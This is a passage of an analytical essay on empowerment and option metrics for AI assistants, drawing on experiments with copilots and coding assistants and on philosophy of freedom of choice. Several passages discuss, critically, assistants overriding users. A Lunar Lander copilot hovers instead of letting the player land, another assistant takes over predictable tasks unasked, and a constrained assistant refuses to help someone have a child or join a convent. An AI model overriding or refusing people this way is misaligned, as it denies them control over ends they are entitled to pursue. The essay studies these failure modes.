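This is a good reply to anyone who thinks the metrics fail at what their designers intended. It does not help someone who wants to use the metrics to sort activities, treating a rise in the score as gathering means and a fall as using them up on an end. A fall in the score is no evidence that a person has reached an end. When the bookkeeper finishes the course, with eight jobs before her and every state counting as a goal, her individual power is 2.90 bits. If the model ends when she takes a job, her power falls to zero, whether she always wanted that job or dreaded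 it. It would also be zero if an accident had left her unable to do anything further.

A rise in power isn't evidence that the bookkeeper is merely preparing for a job, either. In the every-state version, her power rises from 2.69 bits at the start of the course to 2.90 in the third year, as the jobs get closer. The rise is the same whether someone loves the course, as she does, or is waiting for something else, as her colleague is.

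### The link to average reward

Myers and colleagues have a more ambitious reply. They prove that, under certain assumptions, effective empowerment is connected to how well people do by their own lights:

√(effective empowerment) ≤ (β/e) × average reward

Here β is again how reliably people choose what is better for them, and e is about 2.718. The discount γ must be close enough to 1 that the distant future matters. Average reward is what people would obtain, on a scale from 0 to 1, averaged over all the reward functions they might have. For example, if β is 2 and effective empowerment is 0.25, average reward must be at least 0.68. If the theorem applies, an assistant that increases effective empowerment also raises this minimum.

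The theorem guarantees that average reward can't be very low when effective empowerment is high, but it doesn't show that people with low effective empowerment are doing badly. It therefore gives us no reason to think that someone who has settled into the life she wants, and whose choices have become predictable, is worse off than someone who is still deciding.

One assumption is that every way of dividing a fixed amount of reward among the states is equally likely, so before we learn anything about a person, we expect her to care equally about every state. For example, we would expect her to care as much about being alone in a waiting room as about being with a friend. Myers and colleagues say the argument can also work for other distributions if a correction term is added to favor states that people are more likely to find rewarding. To work out the correction, we would need to know something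 about what people value, though not what any particular person values.

The other assumption is that a person could reach any state given unlimited time. In the proof, Myers and colleagues take this to mean that where she ends up in the long run doesn't depend on where she is now. So the theorem doesn't cover choices that close options for good, such as having a child, or the example of the three routes, in which taking a job is final.

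Suppose, though, that a similar guarantee held for the three routes, and that the assistant was as likely to meet someone like the bookkeeper as someone like her colleague. The course would be worth 57.2 to the bookkeeper and 8.4 to her colleague, an average of 32.8, while the certificate would be worth 40.5 to everyone. An assistant that maximized average reward would recommend the certificate, and it would be right to if it couldn't find out which of them it was helping. The bookkeeper would still lose 16.7 units by taking its advice.

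## What tests of empowerment-based assistants show

The assistant that recommends a certificate to everyone is hypothetical, but researchers have built assistants that increase empowerment and measured how much they help. To measure this, they had to decide what counts as helping, and their choices limit what we can learn about mixed goals from the results.

### Reaching an assigned goal

In 2020, Du and colleagues used empowerment to assist real people, and believed they were the first to do so successfully. They began with the grid simulation, in which a wrong guess about the simulated person's goal could leave a heavy block on it. Blocks hemmed her in at the start, and the assistant could slide them into empty squares. One version of the assistant tried to increase the number of different positions she and the blocks could end up in, while others guessed her goal.

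When she started in the center and the assistant had only two candidate goals, one of them correct, guessing worked in every trial and took her 2.6 steps on average. She reached her goal only 55% of the time when neither candidate was correct, and 50% when every square was a candidate. The empowerment version always succeeded but took 4.8 steps.

Twenty people then played *Lunar Lander*, a game in which the player fires thrusters to land a spacecraft between two flags. Each person made 50 attempts with each of two copilots, programs that could override the controls. Du and colleagues rewarded both copilots for successful landings but did not give them the flags' location. One copilot also earned a bonus for keeping the craft where random maneuvers would carry it to widely different places, a quick substitute for calculating empowerment. Players landed 33% of the time with the bonus copilot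 and 17% of the time with the other. They also agreed more strongly that the bonus copilot made parts of the task easier. They rated their own control higher with it too, but that difference could be due to chance after correcting for the number of survey questions.

When the bonus was weighted too heavily, the copilot overrode the player and hovered. Du and colleagues attribute this to an excessive priority on stability. We would also expect it from an option metric, since a craft that has landed can no longer go anywhere. Of these tests, this one comes closest to showing an assistant keeping someone from an end in order to preserve her options. Du and colleagues could avoid the problem by making the bonus small relative to the reward for landing, but only because every player had the same end and the designers knew it.

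*Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* returned to the grid with a new way of estimating effective empowerment, and with simulated people only. With two blocks, the new method did about as well as the old one. With more blocks it did much better, and the old method did worse than an assistant that moved at random. Myers and colleagues then tried *Overcooked*, a game in which two cooks share a kitchen. A program trained to imitate examples of play took the part of the human cook, and the assistant moved ingredients and dishes around. The average scores were:

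| Kitchen | New method | Inferring the cook's rewards | Older empowerment method | Random moves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Asymmetric Advantages** | 72.0 | 60.3 | 36.7 | 59.4 |
| **Coordination Ring** | 8.4 | 6.0 | 5.7 | 6.0 |
| **Cramped Room** | 91.3 | 39.2 | 5.1 | 69.3 |

The new method scored highest in every kitchen. In the cramped room, both the new method and an assistant moving at random scored far higher than the older method, so the random column is the fairer comparison for the new method.

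The assistant also learned to follow the cook's lead. In the ring-shaped kitchen, it waited for the cook to put an onion in one pot and then added another to the same pot, although a second pot was nearly full. A person with plans for the first pot might have appreciated this, but the simulated cook had no plans and took no pleasure in cooking. Neither would have changed the score.

In all these tests, someone other than the person being helped chose the goal. That was a sensible design for the researchers' question, which was whether an assistant can help without knowing the goal. But the tests did not account for a person enjoying a step towards the goal. For example, a player who was happy drifting over the moon's surface would have failed when her time ran out.

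### Finishing a program

The coding assistant that Ellis and colleagues built is a better test case, because many people like programming and also do it for a living. To train the assistant, the procedure cuts each finished program at a random point. A language model then estimates how likely the next token (a word or piece of a word) is, given the program so far, then the next two tokens, then the next three. The probability of a stretch is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so it falls as the stretch grows. The procedure keeps the longest stretch whose probability is above a threshold and trains the assistant to write that stretch.

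The designers choose η, and the threshold is 2^−η. Suppose every token is 90% likely. If η is 0.32, the threshold is about 80%, and the assistant learns to write two tokens, because 0.9² is 0.81, just above the threshold, and 0.9³ is 0.73, below it. If η is 4, the threshold is about 6%, and the assistant learns to write 26 tokens.

Ellis and colleagues set the threshold at 0.32 in their main simulations and at 4 with real programmers, because people in a pilot study tended to prefer 4. At 4, the stretch can include a choice among ten equally likely continuations, provided the rest is nearly certain, since a probability of one in ten is still above the threshold. So some of the text the assistant learned to write for people was not predictable in the ordinary sense.

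In the simulations, a language model played the programmer on 554 competition problems. It solved 17.6% of them with one assistant that had received the new training, and at most 7.0% with other versions of that assistant. But the simulated programmer's instructions left no room for a preference to write the code itself. It was supposed to accept a suggestion that helped and introduced no bugs, and not to reject one for being "minor" or "short".

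One of the scores goes further and counts writing as a cost. A program that fails its tests scores zero, and a program that passes scores:

0.999^(0.1 × tokens read + 0.5 × tokens written)

A programmer who writes all 200 tokens of a correct program herself scores 0.90. If she writes 20 and reads 180 that the assistant suggested, she scores 0.97. The higher score is reasonable if writing is only a way to get a program, but if she enjoyed writing the other 180 tokens herself, the score counts that benefit as a loss.

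Eighteen people took part in the study with real programmers. Each spent 25 minutes on a problem with no assistant, then 15 minutes on the same problem with each of two assistants, without knowing which was which. One was the new assistant, and the other was an untrained model that could suggest at most 20 tokens at a time. When asked which they would most enjoy using in practice, 78% chose the new assistant. It made about 208 suggestions per person, compared with 333 for the untrained model, and its suggestions were about half as long. People accepted 8.1% of its suggestions, compared with 6.2% of the untrained model's, and deleted less of what they had accepted.

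The 78% comes from a question that compared two assistants, so it doesn't show how much people enjoyed programming. Nobody asked whether they had enjoyed it more in the 25 minutes they spent alone. People may have liked the new assistant because it left more of the work to them, or just because it interrupted them less. They were also working on a problem for the second or third time, when even someone who likes routine code might be glad to skip it. The starter code already contained the functions for reading the input, so some of the most routine code was written for them.

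The results therefore neither confirm nor refute the worry about mixed goals. They do show that an assistant can learn where to stop without anyone telling it what the programmer wants.

### Predictable steps and tedious steps

The coding method uses predictability to decide which text a programmer would be glad to let the assistant write. Predictable typing adds little to a programmer's effective empowerment, as with the bookkeeper's choice among eight jobs. But text that is hard to predict may also add little. For example, a joke in a comment doesn't change what the program does.

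Someone may also type predictable text partly for its own sake. For example, a retired engineer who writes small games on Sundays might enjoy typing out the familiar loops. A language model can predict these loops almost perfectly, so the assistant offers to write them for him.

He would lose very little with the editor from the study. He could press Escape to reject a suggestion, and seeing it would spoil no surprise because he already knows what comes next. But Ellis and colleagues also look forward to assistants that infer when a person would predictably take an action and then take it automatically, which would mean finishing the loop before he got to it.

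Outside programming, predictability is an even worse guide. The bookkeeper phones her mother every Sunday at six, which is the most predictable thing in her week. An assistant that took over whatever it could predict would start with that call. Presumably no designer would allow this, but that would be because designers know why people phone their mothers, which the measure doesn't include. The assistant would also leave her to choose among forty insurance policies, however much that bored her, because her choice is hard to predict.

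A beginner loses something different, the chance to practice. The limit on her effective empowerment depends on how uncertain her own next word is. Ellis and colleagues can't measure that uncertainty directly, so they estimate it with a language model that isn't given the problem she is trying to solve. This estimate may be close for an experienced programmer. But a beginner writing her first loop may not know whether it should stop at n or n − 1, while the model assigns nearly all the probability to one of them. The assistant then writes the line she came to practice writing. A model of how beginners write would estimate more uncertainty, and the assistant would leave the line to her, so a better estimate would fix part of the problem.

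An option metric should count the beginner's loss, because someone who can write loops can write more programs later. The coding method misses this loss because it measures only how much her next piece of text helps predict the future, and leaves out the sum over later steps. Myers and colleagues tested an assistant in the grid that used only the next step, and it did far worse than their usual one. A method that included enough later steps might let the beginner struggle, but it would still not protect the engineer, who can already write loops and gains no options by writing another.

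### When AI takes over part of a task

Beginners report a loss of this kind. In *Why Put in This Much Effort?* (2026), students of introductory programming described less enjoyment and less sense of accomplishment when AI removed the struggle. Those who used it to generate code described a more persistent loss than those who used it only for explanations or debugging. One student who had used it only for troubleshooting still said "it takes away my sense of accomplishment". The students chose how much to use AI, so those who relied on it most may have been the least interested to begin with.

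An experiment on essay writing had a more encouraging result. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (Contractor and Reyes, 2026), undergraduates studied an unfamiliar topic and wrote about it, some with randomly assigned access to AI. All of them then took tests without AI, immediately and a week later. The students who had been given AI scored higher on both, though their advantage was smaller after a week, and they said they enjoyed the learning more. The advantage lasted for those who used AI as a tutor but faded for those who had it write for them.

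Students with AI spent less of their time writing and more of it reading and searching, which may be why they enjoyed the session. If so, the result depends on most students preferring reading to writing, and a student who loves writing might have enjoyed it less. *Effects of generative artificial intelligence on students' learning motivation* also cites earlier reviews that associate ChatGPT with better motivation, so it would be wrong to assume that AI usually spoils learning.

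The evidence on creative work is closer to what the worry predicts. *Made in the Image of the Creator?* (2026) compared about 200 people's ratings of work with and without AI. Average intrinsic motivation was 4.93 without AI and 4.08 with it. Extrinsic motivation was also lower with AI, but the effect was less than half as large. The paper suggests that intrinsic motivation depends more on the process and extrinsic motivation more on the product, and that AI takes more away from the process than from the product. If so, an assistant can preserve most of a mixed goal's usefulness while removing much of what made it an end. But if people used AI on pieces they already cared less about, their motivation would have been lower anyway.

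Which part of the work the AI does also matters. For writing jobs with an early creative stage and a later production stage, *Designing human and generative AI collaboration* warns that giving people a passive role in the early stage can lower their satisfaction and the quality of the work, and that stronger writers may lose more. This counts in favor of the coding method, which tries to leave the creative decisions to the person. So does *Developers' Experience with Generative AI Beyond Productivity Assessment* (2026), in which developers found AI useful for monotonous tasks. Nearly half of them disagreed that AI makes work more fulfilling, but that doesn't mean it makes work less fulfilling.

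AI use may also have longer-term effects. *Workplace AI Usage, Intrinsic Motivation, and Job Burnout* surveyed employees twice and linked AI use to later burnout through intrinsic motivation. It controlled for earlier motivation and burnout, but a growing workload could still lead people both to use AI and to burn out.

Most people probably like handing over the dull parts of their work, and predictability may be a fair guide to what most programmers find dull. But the worry about mixed goals concerns the programmers for whom it is a bad guide, and we can learn little about them from an average.

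### An experiment with people who value the task differently

To test the worry directly, researchers could give the same help to people who do the same work for the same pay but value it differently. They could hire programmers to write working code, so that the routine parts would be useful to everyone. Some weeks earlier, they would offer each programmer two jobs of equal length that produce the same program, one writing the routine parts herself and the other checking routine parts that a machine has written. If she would rather write for £15 than check for £20, writing is worth at least £5 more to her than checking. This version of the substitute test is done in advance because using an assistant might change what she likes.

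The researchers would then form two groups, one of people who would give up pay to write routine code and one of people who would give up pay to avoid it. The groups should match in skill, speed and style, so that their code would be equally predictable to an assistant. Everyone would work on comparable problems in three ways, in random order: alone, with an assistant that automatically writes the predictable parts, and with an assistant that writes just as much code but in random places. If people disliked both assistants equally, their objection would be to help in general rather than to losing the routine parts.

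Afterwards, the researchers would count the working programs and ask people how much they had enjoyed the programming, rather than which assistant they preferred. The enjoyment ratings, out of 100, might look like this:

| | Working alone | Assistant writes the predictable parts |
|---|---|---|
| **People who like routine code** | 70 | 50 |
| **People who dislike it** | 40 | 60 |
| **Average** | 55 | 55 |

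If both groups also finished more programs, the measures in the existing tests would show a success for everyone. Average enjoyment would show no harm either, even though half of the participants had lost 20 points. If the people who like routine code enjoyed themselves just as much with the assistant, perhaps because they found the remaining decisions equally absorbing, the worry would be much weaker, at least for programming.

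A repeat of the experiment should let people decline suggestions. If those who like routine code decline them and enjoy the work as much as before, the problem is that the assistant acts without asking, and which text it suggests matters much less. The experiment should also include beginners and test them without help a week later, since they might enjoy the session more with the assistant and still be unable to write a loop.

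## Whether a richer metric could tell means from ends

If that experiment found that an assistant spoils routine coding for people who enjoy it, its designers would probably try to improve the metric before giving it up. They could count how people reach an outcome as well as the outcome itself, or give some goals more weight than others. They could also use the score only as a limit on what the assistant may do, or ask people what they want. Economists argued about a similar measure in the 1990s, while trying to work out how much freedom a person has.

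### Three axioms for counting options

Pattanaik and Xu (1990), in *On Ranking Opportunity Sets in Terms of Freedom of Choice*, considered how to rank menus, the sets of options a person can choose from. They started from three axioms:

1. Any two menus with only one option offer equal freedom.
2. A menu of two options offers more freedom than a menu with only one of them.
3. Adding the same new option to two menus doesn't change which of them offers more freedom.

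They proved that anyone who accepts all three and ranks menus consistently has to rank them by the number of options, a principle they themselves called "naive".

We can see how the proof works by comparing two menus of jobs, one with surveying and teaching and the other with clerical work and nursing. By the first axiom, surveying alone offers as much freedom as clerical work alone. By the third, they stay equal if we add teaching to each, so surveying or teaching offers as much freedom as clerical work or teaching. Teaching alone also equals nursing alone, and adding clerical work to each makes clerical work or teaching equal to clerical work or nursing. The two original menus are therefore equal, although they have no job in common. The same steps work for longer menus of equal length, and the second axiom puts longer menus above shorter ones.

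The third axiom is doubtful when options are alike. Suppose one menu contains only a surveying job and another only a nursing job, and we add to each menu a surveying job at the firm next door. The axioms require the menus to stay equal, but only the second now offers a choice of career, because the two surveying jobs in the first are nearly the same.

The economist Amartya Sen objected to the first axiom. Suppose you want to walk home from the office. In one case you may only walk, and in the other you may only hop on one leg. Each case gives you one option, so by the axiom they offer equal freedom. Sen thought this absurd, because he held that we can't judge how much effective freedom a person has without considering what she prefers.

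A defender can reply that you have no choice in either case. Gustafsson (2019), in *A Paradox for the Intrinsic Value of Freedom of Choice*, accepts that it may be better overall to be forced into a good outcome than a bad one, but he denies that freedom of choice can explain the difference when neither situation offers any. This seems right about freedom of choice, but it doesn't help anyone who wants to use the count to decide how to assist people. An assistant that could get you permission either to walk or to hop should get you permission to walk. The Neutrality axiom behind individual power has the same problem, because it makes a guaranteed job in surveying worth no more to the bookkeeper than a guaranteed job in insurance.

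### Counting how an outcome came about

In 1997, Sen distinguished culmination outcomes from comprehensive outcomes. A culmination outcome is what a person ends up with, while a comprehensive outcome also includes how that result came about, such as who chose it and what else was available. Gustafsson cites an earlier example of Sen's that illustrates the difference. Two people are starving, one because he has no choice and the other because he refuses food for religious reasons. They end up equally hungry, but Sen thinks the second is better off because he could have eaten.

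An option metric could count comprehensive outcomes. "Becoming a surveyor after three years of fieldwork" and "becoming a surveyor after an online certificate" would then be separate goals, though both end in the same job. Heitzig and Potham already allow for something like this, suggesting that when several routes lead to the same state, each possible goal could be a course of events starting from the present instead of a state to reach.

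This would help with goals that are parts of larger ends. A golfer who holes a putt and a golfer whose device drops the ball into the hole may have the same score, so the device would be a perfect substitute for putting if we counted final scores, but not if we counted histories. Similarly, "staying with Daniel when she could have gone to Iceland" would be a different goal for the bookkeeper from "staying with Daniel when she had nowhere else to go". If she partly values having chosen him, only the first would give her what she values.

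But every other history becomes a goal too. Suppose she can choose a field module or a laboratory module in each year of the course. That gives eight ways through the course and, with eight possible jobs at the end, 64 combinations of modules and job. Under the earlier settings, with only jobs as goals, the course scored 1.78 bits and the certificate 2.39. If each combination is a goal, the course scores 4.78 bits and comes first.

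This is the right answer for the bookkeeper, but for a bad reason. The course also comes first for her colleague, who hates fieldwork. And if the certificate lets students choose any one of ten nearly identical textbooks, there are 80 ways to take the certificate and get a job, which raises its score to 5.71 bits and puts it back on top. The count gives a summer on the cliffs no more weight than the choice of textbook. The designers could leave the textbooks out, but only by relying on their own view of which histories people care about.

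A less obvious problem is that once a description of an option includes the alternatives, two menus can no longer share an option. Choosing surveying over nursing and choosing surveying over teaching are different comprehensive outcomes. The third axiom requires adding the same option to two menus, which is now impossible, because adding an option to a menu also changes the options already there. Gustafsson leaves the alternatives out to keep his discussion simple. A designer who includes them would need a new argument for simply adding up the options.

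### Giving some goals more weight

Sen's objection suggests a more direct repair, which is to give more weight to the goals a person cares about. In their conclusion, Heitzig and Potham propose a version of this that replaces the plain sum over possible goals with an average weighted by how likely the person is to have each goal, and updates the weights as evidence comes in. By changing how quickly the assistant learns and unlearns these weights, designers could produce anything from an assistant that only empowers people to one that only serves their inferred goals.

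Suppose the assistant considers nine goals for the bookkeeper, which are the eight jobs and three years of fieldwork. It gives the fieldwork a weight of w and divides the rest equally among the jobs. Using the same discount and exponent as before, and leaving out the logarithm because it doesn't affect the order, the scores are:

course = 0.43(1 − w) + 0.53w

certificate = 0.66(1 − w)

The certificate scores higher if w is zero, and the course scores higher once w is above about 0.30. An assistant that gave fieldwork a weight of 0.4 for the bookkeeper and zero for her colleague would recommend the course to the bookkeeper and the certificate to her colleague. This is the advice we wanted, and none of the unweighted metrics could produce it.

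The assistant still has to find out that the weights should be 0.4 and zero. If it starts by giving fieldwork a weight of 0.1 and then learns that the bookkeeper spends her weekends on cliffs, which is six times as likely for someone whose goal is fieldwork as for someone whose goal is a job, the weight rises to 0.4. But if her colleague spends weekends on cliffs because she is afraid of failing the exam, the assistant will make the same inference about the colleague and recommend three years of something she hates, which is the kind of mistake the designers had turned to option metrics to avoid.

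The speed of learning raises a similar problem. If the assistant forgets quickly, it may conclude from a month of loan forms that the bookkeeper has lost interest in rocks, but if it forgets slowly, it may still be steering her toward geology two years after she decides she would rather live near her mother.

Designers could manage with less evidence by asking what a reasonable person might want. Peter Jones and Robert Sugden, whose work Gustafsson builds on, proposed that adding an option should increase the value of a person's choice only if some reasonable person in her position might prefer it to every option she already has. This test would let designers drop goals such as being miserable on a geology course without learning anything about the bookkeeper in particular. It would not help them distinguish her from her colleague, since a reasonable person could either love or hate fieldwork.

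Even correct weights may describe a mixed goal badly. If the weights are probabilities, the assistant treats the bookkeeper as wanting either fieldwork or a job, when she wants both. If they represent how much each goal matters to her, the assistant adds up two values that may depend on each other, as the beauty and usefulness of the cook's pan did. Designers could combine this amendment with the previous one by adding "fieldwork followed by a job in geology" as a single goal with its own weight, but they would have to know how much the combination matters to her to choose that weight. Somebody therefore has to classify her goals before the weighted metric can use the classification.

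### A floor under people's options

Heitzig and Potham mention that designers could use long-term power as a constraint instead of a score to increase, for example by requiring that it never fall below its starting level. Within that limit, an assistant could help people in some other way, such as by learning what they want. This would fit the idea that options are a safeguard, and it would remove the assistant's reason to talk a happy student into getting a certificate.

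One version of the constraint compares the future after an action with one in which people's power stays at its present level. With the earlier settings and one person, Heitzig and Potham's objective adds a penalty of 1/8 for a year at 3 bits and 1/4 for a year at 2 bits. The yearly discount factor is 0.9, so a constant penalty that lasts forever totals ten times the penalty for one year. If the bookkeeper now has 3 bits, the assistant may take any action whose expected total penalty is at most 1.25.

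Suppose the geology course would leave her with 2 bits of power for three years and 4 bits after that. Having a child would permanently reduce her power to 2.5 bits, and joining an enclosed convent to 1 bit. We can compare the constraint with a lower, fixed floor that allows anything no worse than having 2 bits forever.

| | Total penalty | Power must not fall (limit 1.25) | Floor of 2 bits (limit 2.50) |
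|---|---|---|---|
| **Geology course** | 1.13 | Allowed | Allowed |
| **Having a child** | 1.77 | Blocked | Allowed |
| **Joining a convent** | 5.00 | Blocked | Blocked |

"Blocked" means that the assistant may not help, though the bookkeeper may still go ahead without it. The strict constraint permits mixed goals that reduce a person's options for a while and later restore them, such as studying, training for a race or writing a first novel. It rules out help with many commitments that reduce options permanently, however much the person wants them. With the lower floor, the assistant could help the bookkeeper have a child, but it would still refuse to help a woman become a nun, even if she had wanted to be one since she was twelve.

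A floor also affects people differently depending on how many options they have. A rich man can give away half his options and stay well above 2 bits. A widow of 88 may be close to the floor already, so the assistant might have to refuse to help her move in with her daughter. Her power will probably decline whatever anyone does, so a rule that it must never fall may be impossible to satisfy. Heitzig and Potham recognize that their constraint can lead to problems with no solution.

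Children raise a further difficulty. For more than one person, the formula for combined power is −log₂ Σ 2^(−ξI), where I is each person's individual power and the sum covers everyone. With ξ at 1, two parents with 3 bits each have a combined power of 2 bits. If they have a child with 3 bits and lose no options themselves, the combined power falls to 1.42 bits. Any new person lowers the total unless her power is infinite, because she adds a term to the sum. Under the strict constraint, an assistant therefore couldn't help a couple have a child even if they lost no options and the child had a wide choice of futures. The formula works better for a fixed population, and Heitzig and Potham expect problems about population ethics to arise. But this problem is more serious than the lost holidays that Myers and colleagues worried about, since it doesn't depend on how designers count the parents'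 options.

Despite this, a low floor seems to be the most useful amendment so far because it limits the damage from a wrong guess about what someone wants. The robot that pushed a heavy block onto a person's goal would have been less dangerous if it had been required to keep her other exits open. But a floor doesn't identify a person's ends, so the assistant still needs another way to learn them. Designers could let people waive the floor for an end they care about enough, but then someone has to find out whether they care that much.

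### Asking the person

The simplest way to learn what the bookkeeper wants from the course is to ask her. The assistant could apply the substitute test by asking whether she would prefer an online course that led to the same jobs. She would say no and her colleague would say yes, so the assistant could recommend a different route to each.

An assistant based on Heitzig and Potham's objective would have a reason to check that a person meant what she said, but no reason to ask why she wants it. Heitzig and Potham consider a person who chooses between two irreversible actions but makes a mistake 10% of the time. With a discount of 0.99 per step, her capability for the action she wants is 0.89 if the assistant obeys immediately and 0.96 if it asks her to confirm once. Asking a second time would lower it slightly because of the extra delay.

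In another of their examples, a robot has several buttons, each labeled with a plan it promises to follow. It chooses plans that together serve as many of the bookkeeper's possible goals as they can, and she presses whichever button suits her. This is an attractive way to help because she can get her course without anyone inferring her motives. But the robot still wouldn't know whether she wanted the fieldwork or only the jobs. That may not matter when she enrols, but it will a year later if the university replaces the field trips with videos.

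Asking for her reasons is harder, because answers can mean different things. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a child who sees an ice cream and shouts "goody!" The shout expresses delight, while saying that she likes ice cream reports how she feels. She makes a value judgment in Dewey's sense only when she considers whether the ice cream is worth having, given what follows from it. If the bookkeeper tells an assistant that she loves rocks, she could be doing any of these, and only a value judgment would help much in deciding whether she should spend three years on them.

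Dewey's account of how ends form raises a deeper problem. A hungry newborn cries without any purpose. After a few feeds, she learns that crying brings milk, and only then can she cry in order to get it. If adults' ends form in a similar way, then before her first field trip the bookkeeper may only be able to predict whether she will want fieldwork for its own sake.

This is a good reason to ask again later, and perhaps to arrange a weekend trip before asking. Dewey compared value judgments to hypotheses, which people test by acting on them and seeing whether they like the results. An assistant could help with the test, but its help might also change the result. Dewey thought that parents shape what their children come to want by how they respond to crying. Similarly, if the assistant answers every question about geology with a list of vacancies, the bookkeeper may begin to think of her course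 mainly as a way to get a job.

She may also be wrong about her reasons. Dewey observed that people can keep up a habit long after forgetting why they began it. A man who has gone to the same choir for thirty years might say he goes for the music, and discover only when his friends leave that he went for the company.

We could still ask people for more than a list of goals. Ryan Lowe and colleagues argue in *Full-Stack Alignment* (2025) for "thick" models of value, which have more structure than a preference ranking and can distinguish a person's enduring values from her passing preferences. Such a model of the bookkeeper might record that she wants to understand landscapes, wants the understanding to be her own, and would postpone her studies if her mother fell ill. An assistant could then work out that she would object to the videos even if they led to the same qualification.

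Heitzig is one of Lowe's co-authors, but in their own paper he and Potham say that an approach based on values seems to require even stronger assumptions about how well an AI system understands meaning. They wanted a metric that uses mostly the structure of the world, such as which states can follow which. Relying on the system's grasp of meaning carries a real risk, since a system that misunderstands what the bookkeeper means by "understanding landscapes" could mislead her in ways that a count of jobs would not. The risk may be worth taking, because the difference between studying a cliff for its own sake and studying it for a salary is partly a difference in what the study means to her. But an assistant that modeled what things mean to her would be learning her ends from her explanation of them, and the option count would contribute very little.

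### Choice as a mixed goal

The best defense of option metrics, which requires none of these amendments, is that having options is itself a mixed goal, one that people value both as a means and as an end. If so, an assistant that gives people more options is also giving them something they want for its own sake.

The instrumental half of this claim is easy to accept, and the political philosopher Ian Carter gives a version of it that suits the metrics well. In *A Measure of Freedom* (1999), he argues that freedom has "non-specific" value, which we can't reduce to the value of the particular things we are free to do. The bookkeeper doesn't know what she will want at fifty, so she has a reason to keep some options open without knowing which she will use, much as she has a reason to save money without knowing what she will spend it on. When we know nothing about which options will matter, it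 makes sense to count them equally.

Counting all options equally is less sensible once we know something about what a person wants. The bookkeeper is unsure about her life at fifty, but she knows she likes rocks, and an equal count ignores this. Options also have non-specific instrumental value only if they will eventually serve some end. If nobody ever wanted to do any of the things she is free to do, her freedom to do them would have no instrumental value.

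Bartling, Fehr and Herz (2014) give evidence for the other half of the claim in *The Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights*. (Like Gustafsson, they use "intrinsic" for what we call final value.) In their experiment, a participant could make a decision that affected her earnings or hand it over to someone else. She first said how much effort the other person would have to make before she would hand it over. This gave the researchers two gambles that she considered equally good, one in which she kept control and one in which she gave it up. Later, she put a price on each gamble when neither gave her any control. If she cared only about money, the two prices should have been the same, but most participants put a higher price on the gamble that had originally involved giving up control. For example, someone who priced the gambles at £10 and £11.50 had been giving up £1.50 to make the decision herself.

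This is a careful version of the substitute test, since it compares making a decision with getting equally good results without making it. But it doesn't show why people valued making the decision. In *On the roots of the intrinsic value of decision rights*, Ferreira, Hanaki and Tarroux (2020) report experiments in France and Japan that separated the wishes for power, self-reliance and independence from others. People in both countries valued control for its own sake, and self-reliance was the only motive with a significant effect.

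If that is right, the evidence supports option metrics less than it first seems to, because wanting to rely on oneself is different from wanting more options. The retired engineer who likes typing his own loops wants to rely on himself, and an assistant that types them for him may take away what he wanted while leaving all his options open. The experiments are also about who makes a decision, so they don't show that people would pay to have nine options instead of eight.

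Gustafsson denies that freedom of choice has any final value. He argues that if it did, five claims would be true, but they can't all be true. In his example, a person might be able to buy insurance, go without it or get it free. A rational person could prefer either buying insurance or going without it, but would prefer free insurance to both.

1. A choice between buying insurance and going without is better, as freedom of choice, than having to buy it.
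2. Adding options that everyone rational would reject doesn't make freedom of choice better.
3. Adding options never makes it worse.
4. If two menus have only one option each, neither offers better freedom of choice than the other.
5. If one menu is at least as good as a second, and the second is at least as good as a third, the first is at least as good as the third.

By the second and third claims, having to take free insurance gives exactly as much freedom of choice as being able to choose between free insurance, buying insurance and going without. Having all three options gives at least as much freedom of choice as having only the last two, which gives more than having to buy insurance. So having to take free insurance gives more freedom of choice than having to buy it. This contradicts the fourth claim, since neither situation offers any choice.

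Thomas Hurka rejects the second claim. He thinks it is good to make a difference to the world, and that a person with ten options makes more of a difference than someone with only the best one, because she can "say no nine times". Gustafsson replies with the example of an employee whose boss lets her take a pay cut of any size. She now has many more options to refuse, but it is hard to believe that being able to refuse them is good for its own sake.

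He also has a more general argument. Suppose the free insurance comes in three versions so alike that it would be irrational to prefer one to another. The two extra versions add nothing to the value of the person's choice. If we then make them worse, until one costs money and the other provides no cover, we get the original menu of three. It seems odd that this would improve her freedom of choice.

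Gustafsson's reply to Hurka seems convincing, and it also counts against option metrics. If the employee could choose her present salary or any of eight lower ones, and each counted as a goal, her individual power would rise from zero to 3.17 bits. Anyone who measures the final value of choice by the number of options must agree with Hurka about the pay cuts.

But we can reject this way of counting without accepting Gustafsson's conclusion. Jones and Sugden, who discovered a similar paradox, think people mean at least two things by the value of choice: the value of a menu that suits different reasonable tastes, and the value of having to make a significant decision. Gustafsson answers that the paradox returns if we consider the overall value of choice, which includes both. His answer depends on his third claim, which is doubtful for the second kind of value. A person who has to weigh the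 cost of insurance against the risk of going without makes a significant decision. If someone then offers her free insurance, she no longer has anything to weigh. She is better off, but if making the decision was worth something for its own sake, she has lost that value.

There is a reasonable case that choice has final value, and a strong case that this value doesn't simply grow with the number of options. Both support including choice among the goods an assistant should care about, but not measuring all the other goods by it. Someone who valued only her options would have no reason to use any of them except to get more. The participants in the experiment were weighing control against something else they wanted, since they were willing to give it up if the other person made enough effort.

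Suppose the bookkeeper would pay £5,000 to choose between the geology course and the certificate herself, even if she knew that someone else would pick the same one for her. An assistant that leaves the choice to her gives her something she values. But she gets that value whichever one she picks, so it gives her no reason to prefer one to the other.
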